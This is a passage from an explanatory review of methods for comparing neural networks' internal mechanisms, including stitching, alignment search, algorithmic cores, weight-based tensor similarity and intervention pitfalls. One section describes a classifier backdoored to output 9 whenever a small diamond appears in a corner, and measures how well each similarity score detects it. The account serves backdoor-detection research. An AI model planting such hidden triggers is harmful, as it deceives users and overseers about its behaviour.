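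where *N* is the number of networks, $f_i$ is the rest of network *i*, *y* is the output that the transplanted information calls for, and ℓ measures the error. The sum includes both directions between each pair of networks. It also includes swaps within a single network (*i* = *j*), which penalise a matrix for selecting activity that the network doesn't use. The final score is the accuracy on new swaps in whichever direction works worst.

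Stitching ten networks to one another in both directions takes 90 maps, whereas MAS needs ten matrices. Grant tested only pairs and notes that adding more networks could make the alignments worse.

Grant trained small networks on counting tasks. In the main task, the network receives 1 to 20 object symbols and then a trigger symbol, after which it must produce one response symbol for each object symbol and stop. In GRU recurrent networks, MAS could transfer this behaviour with as few as four dimensions. A stitching map was almost perfect with only two dimensions, which fits the argument that stitching is a less demanding test.

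### Where transplants and similarity scores disagree

In two GRUs that differed only in their random starting weights, RSA was lower for the input embeddings than for the hidden states, but MAS transferred the behaviour successfully at both layers. The two methods disagreed partly because Grant computed RSA by correlating the ranks of the distances. Correlating the distances themselves raised RSA almost to its ceiling.

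The comparison between GRUs and transformers is more informative. Their hidden states scored higher on RSA and CKA than Grant considers warranted, but MAS accuracy was low. Earlier work found that a GRU carries its count forward in the hidden state, while these transformers recompute it at every step from the earlier symbols, so overwriting a transformer's hidden state at one position doesn't change its later outputs. The same swap would presumably fail between two copies of one transformer, so the low score depends on where the experimenter intervened as well as on which networks were compared. The score still reflects a real difference in mechanism that the geometry of the hidden states does not show.

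MAS can also test one variable at a time. Grant compared GRUs trained on the main counting task with others trained to output the count's remainder after division by four, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of three. Distributed alignment search found a single number variable in each network, but transplanting that variable between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. Some of this difference is expected, because a network that outputs only a remainder does not have to keep the full count.

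In a test on larger models, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on toxic or non-toxic text. Transplants between two toxic models were more accurate than transplants between a toxic and a non-toxic model, but transplants between two non-toxic models did not differ significantly in accuracy from the mixed ones. Accuracy meant predicting the donor's next words, so the result may reflect differences in what the models write as much as in how they produce it.

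MAS still cannot distinguish the comparing and counting networks at their hidden layer. Each has one direction along which the activation equals the output. This is the sum of the two neurons in the comparing network, and the first neuron minus twice the second in the counting network. Replacing that component transfers the answer from either network to the other and within each network, so MAS would give a perfect score. Success at one layer shows that the later steps can use the same information, but not that the earlier steps produced it the same way, so an experimenter also has to test intermediate steps.

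A low MAS score is ambiguous too, because two networks could get one whether or not they share an algorithm. Consider two Clock networks for modular addition, each with one circle but at different frequencies. They follow the same steps, but their points for the sum lie in a different order around the circle. No rotation can reorder them, so a transplanted point would usually give the wrong answer. Relabelling the inputs restores the match, but the experimenter has to know which relabelling to try. Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms, and MAS would also fail to match the Clock's point at the sum to the Pizza's average, because no rotation can halve every angle.

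### Extracting an algorithmic core

MAS needs at least two networks. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, instead finds an algorithmic core in each network separately and then compares the cores. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a layer that is sufficient and necessary for a task. It is sufficient if the network still performs the task when the experimenter keeps only the core, and necessary if performance falls to about chance when the experimenter removes it.

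The method looks for directions that vary across inputs and also affect the output. Let *H* hold the centred activations, with one row per input, and let *J* hold the Jacobians, which record how much each task output would change if each activation changed slightly. The method calculates

$$HJ^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad \text{core}=\mathrm{span}(H^{\top}U_r)$$

where $U_r$ contains the *r* leading columns of *U*. An experimenter then tests the core by keeping or removing it.

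This filters out some idle activity, but not all. The core leaves out an idle neuron whose activation is unrelated to the output. But if an idle neuron holds three times the value of a working neuron, the core is a direction made up of one part working neuron and three parts idle neuron. This direction passes both tests, because keeping it preserves the working neuron's value and removing it erases that value, even though nine-tenths of the core's variance comes from the idle neuron.

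The method can also miss a core. In the counting network's hidden layer, only the second neuron is correlated with the output over the four inputs, so the method selects that neuron alone. That neuron is not sufficient, because it is zero for both 0, 0 and 0, 1, which need different outputs. Schiffman acknowledges that a selected core is not guaranteed to be compact or to pass the tests on new inputs, and relies on running the tests to find out.

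### Cores in trained transformers

Schiffman applied the method to networks ranging from one-layer transformers to six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. For the language models, performance is the probability that a model's preference ranks two opposite prompts correctly. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score near 0 means the model's answers are reversed.

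| Task | Dimensions in the core | Keeping only the core | Removing the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a four-state random sequence | 3 of 64 | accuracy 0.748, unchanged | accuracy 0.24 to 0.26 |
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | 1 | at least 0.91 | at most 0.25 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 16 to 143, over two positions | above 0.99 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

In the first task, each state repeats with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next one in a cycle. Three transformers with different starting weights had cores that pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with an overlap of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks whose neurons have no common order should have an overlap about this low, since two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional layer overlap by about 0.05 on average. When Schiffman allowed linear maps between the cores, they matched closely,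 with correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and between 0.93 and 0.96 for the three pairs of best-matched directions.

High correlations alone are weak evidence here, because random three-dimensional subspaces in a control experiment reached 0.89 and 0.65 on the first two correlations. Only the third correlation clearly separated them from the cores, at 0.16 for the random subspaces and 0.95 for the cores.

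Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts each core's next state from its current one. The rule's eigenvalues were close to those of the random process that generated the data, which Schiffman interprets as a sign that the networks represent the process's dynamics. But any layer that linearly encodes the process's current state would give these eigenvalues, as would the raw input symbols, because the regression then measures how the data move from one state to the next. The match confirms what the cores encode, but it doesn't show that the networks compute it by the same steps.

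In modular addition, a compact core appeared when the networks began to answer new pairs correctly. A rule fitted to the effect of adding 1 was a set of rotations, whose frequencies differed between networks. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place the answer on a circle, so the one a network uses can't be identified from rotations in a late layer.

With continued training under weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks came close to using all 26 available frequencies. Spreading the same total contribution over more frequencies reduces the sum of squared weights, just as splitting 1 into two halves reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but more had to be removed to disrupt it. If two networks ended with all 26 frequencies at matching strengths, their idealised CKA would be 1, even if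 they had started with no frequency in common and never changed their algorithm.

The language-model results include strong evidence of causal control. Reversing the one-dimensional core for verbs changed the probability of "is" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 0.51 to 0.01, and that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. It also produced agreement errors throughout longer generated texts. The positions of prompts along this direction correlated across model families at 0.62 to 0.94. These correlations are less informative about mechanism, because position predicts each model's preference for a singular or plural verb almost linearly. Two models that prefer the same verbs would therefore have correlated positions even if they determined the number differently.

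The results on indirect objects cover an intermediate step, in which the model has to carry information from the second "Ben" to the end of the sentence about Ann and Ben. A core at the end alone could control the answer but wasn't necessary, since performance stayed between 0.80 and 1 without it. Schiffman therefore extracted cores at both positions and fitted a linear rule to predict the second from the first. When the first core was swapped, a model's own rule explained 77 per cent of the change in the second on average. A rule transferred from another model, after aligning the two models' activations, explained 60 per cent, compared with none when the alignment used shuffled data.

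This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching outputs, because models could solve the same task in different ways. But the match is coarse, because a linear rule between two positions does not identify the attention heads that implement it.

### Comparing weights without data

Transplants and cores both depend on the inputs that the experimenter chooses. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a score that depends only on the weights. It applies to multilinear networks, which multiply activations together instead of using functions such as ReLU. A bilinear layer, the basic component, calculates

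$$\mathcal A(x)=D\big((L\tilde x)\odot(R\tilde x)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the input with an extra 1 in front, *L*, *R* and *D* are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is a polynomial in the inputs. The attention mechanism has a similar version without its usual exponential function. Standard transformers and ReLU networks fall outside the method.

The coefficients of the polynomials form a table with several dimensions, called a tensor. Tensor similarity is the cosine between the tensors *A* and *B* of two networks:

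$$\mathrm{sim}_M(A,B)=\frac{\langle A\,|\,M\,|\,B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert_M\,\lVert B\rVert_M}$$

The matrix *M* determines how much each coefficient counts. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues recommend a choice of *M* that makes the numerator the average inner product of the two networks' outputs over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The method calculates this average from the networks' weights, without sampling any inputs.

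For a single layer, the score is 1 exactly when the two functions are the same apart from a positive scale factor. It therefore cannot separate two algorithms that compute the same function. Suppose one bilinear layer detects whether two items differ by subtracting them and squaring the result, while another squares their total and subtracts four times their product:

$$(x_1-x_2)^2=(x_1+x_2)^2-4x_1x_2$$

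The two layers have a tensor similarity of 1, even though one compares and the other counts. A third layer could calculate $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, which gives the same answers as the first two when both items are 0 or 1, but not for other numbers. Its similarity to them is 0.47. The score therefore detects a difference in function that a test on the four task inputs would miss, but not the difference between comparing and counting.

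Calculating the full tensor for a deep network would take too much computation, so the method works through the layers in turn and removes only the redundancy within each layer. Suppose one network squares two inputs and then multiplies the squares, while another multiplies the inputs and then squares the product. Both output $x_1^2x_2^2$ for every input, but the layer-by-layer calculation that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give for bilinear layers assigns them a similarity of 0, because their first layers produce polynomials with no terms in common. An exact average over random inputs would give 1. A low score for deep networks can therefore come from a difference in function or in intermediate steps, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

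The experiments mainly test whether the score detects changes in function during training. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to label any house-number digit as 9 if a small black diamond appeared in the corner. This backdoor worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81 per cent. They measured how sharply each score separated versions of the network from before and after the backdoor. Output similarity on ordinary images gave a separation of 0.09, direct comparison of weights 0.15, and tensor similarity 0.24. Restricting tensor similarity to the output for 9 raised the separation to 0.43. Output similarity on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that test requires knowing about the diamond in advance.

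Tensor similarity covers every input, which helps in finding a backdoor but also counts behaviour on inputs that never occur. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared it with output similarity on nine kinds of input. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of them, but only 0.61 when one of the four input numbers was always −10. The networks had learned never to choose that position, so many of their weights had no effect on the answer.

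### Activations that a network never produces

Interventions have a related weakness in that they can create states that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, some points will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

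The researchers found such divergence in language models with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes' activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and a version of distributed alignment search. Divergence alone doesn't invalidate a result. If the unusual part of an activation doesn't affect any later layer, it doesn't undermine a claim about what those layers compute.

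It can also activate a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three ReLU neurons that chooses class A if their sum is positive and class B otherwise. An experimenter adds the average difference between A and B to two class B activations:

| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
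| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B case after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B case after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to A, as intended, but in the first case the change works through neuron 3, which is never active for natural inputs of either class. An experimenter who looked only at the output would think they had found how the network normally produces A.

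Such a change can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal. The altered activation then produces class C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas a natural activation does so only above 1. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would not notice this difference.

This concern applies to every causal test in this section. Stitching feeds a network activations that may lack its natural variation. MAS combines part of one network's activation with the rest of another's. Removing a core leaves a remainder that may never occur by itself. Two networks could appear to exchange information through routes that neither normally uses. A failed swap is also less conclusive, because the receiving network may be reacting to an unnatural combination.

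Grant and colleagues' partial remedy is a penalty from Model Alignment Search, which Grant had proposed for comparisons with brains, where researchers can often record activity but not alter it. The penalty increases with an altered activation's distance from natural activations that have the values the swap was meant to produce. If the swap was meant to produce a count of five, these would be activations recorded when the count was five. In the 2025 study of divergence, a mild penalty brought altered activations in a language model closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

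In an artificial dataset with two relevant dimensions, training with this penalty alone reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. Alignments with less divergence were also more accurate on classes outside their training set, and divergence explained 73 per cent of the variation in that accuracy. But Grant and colleagues stress that staying closer to natural activations reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating hidden routes. They have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence, because whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

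### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even with natural activations, an intervention may not single out one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this by looking for explanations in two ways in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the same task as the comparing and counting networks.

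In a search that began with circuits, Méloux and colleagues listed the possible subnetworks and kept those that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations and the interpretations of the neurons before it. More than one interpretation can fit. For example, the counting network's first neuron has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs, so it computes OR if everything above 0 counts as "true" and AND if only 2 does. Often only one interpretation also fits the later neurons, but in a larger circuit several can.

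The other search began with algorithms. The researchers proposed two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if every interchange intervention had the predicted effect. The searches found:

| Search | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits first | 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total |
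| Algorithms first | 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two algorithms |

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match in the algorithm search.

These totals overstate the number of different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations, so the 159 matches involve only two algorithms. The circuit search also required only the right outputs and consistent labels, a weaker test than an intervention. But the algorithm search used interventions with perfect accuracy, and it still didn't rule out either candidate.

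This makes it hard to compare networks by first explaining each one. Two researchers could study identical networks, report different algorithms, and conclude that the networks work differently. They could also find one algorithm that fits two dissimilar networks and conclude that the networks share a mechanism, without noticing that many other algorithms also fit each network. Direct transplants don't require choosing an algorithm for each network, but the ambiguity remains, as the perfect transplant between the comparing and counting networks shows.

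Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. A researcher can accept several explanations when claiming only that the same intervention has the same effect in two networks. Claiming that both networks follow one particular algorithm rather than another requires more evidence.

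In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest using stricter tests that account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out, and looking for agreement between several kinds of evidence. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The decrease was significant up to four gates.

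It is uncertain how far these results extend to large models, where nobody can list every circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.
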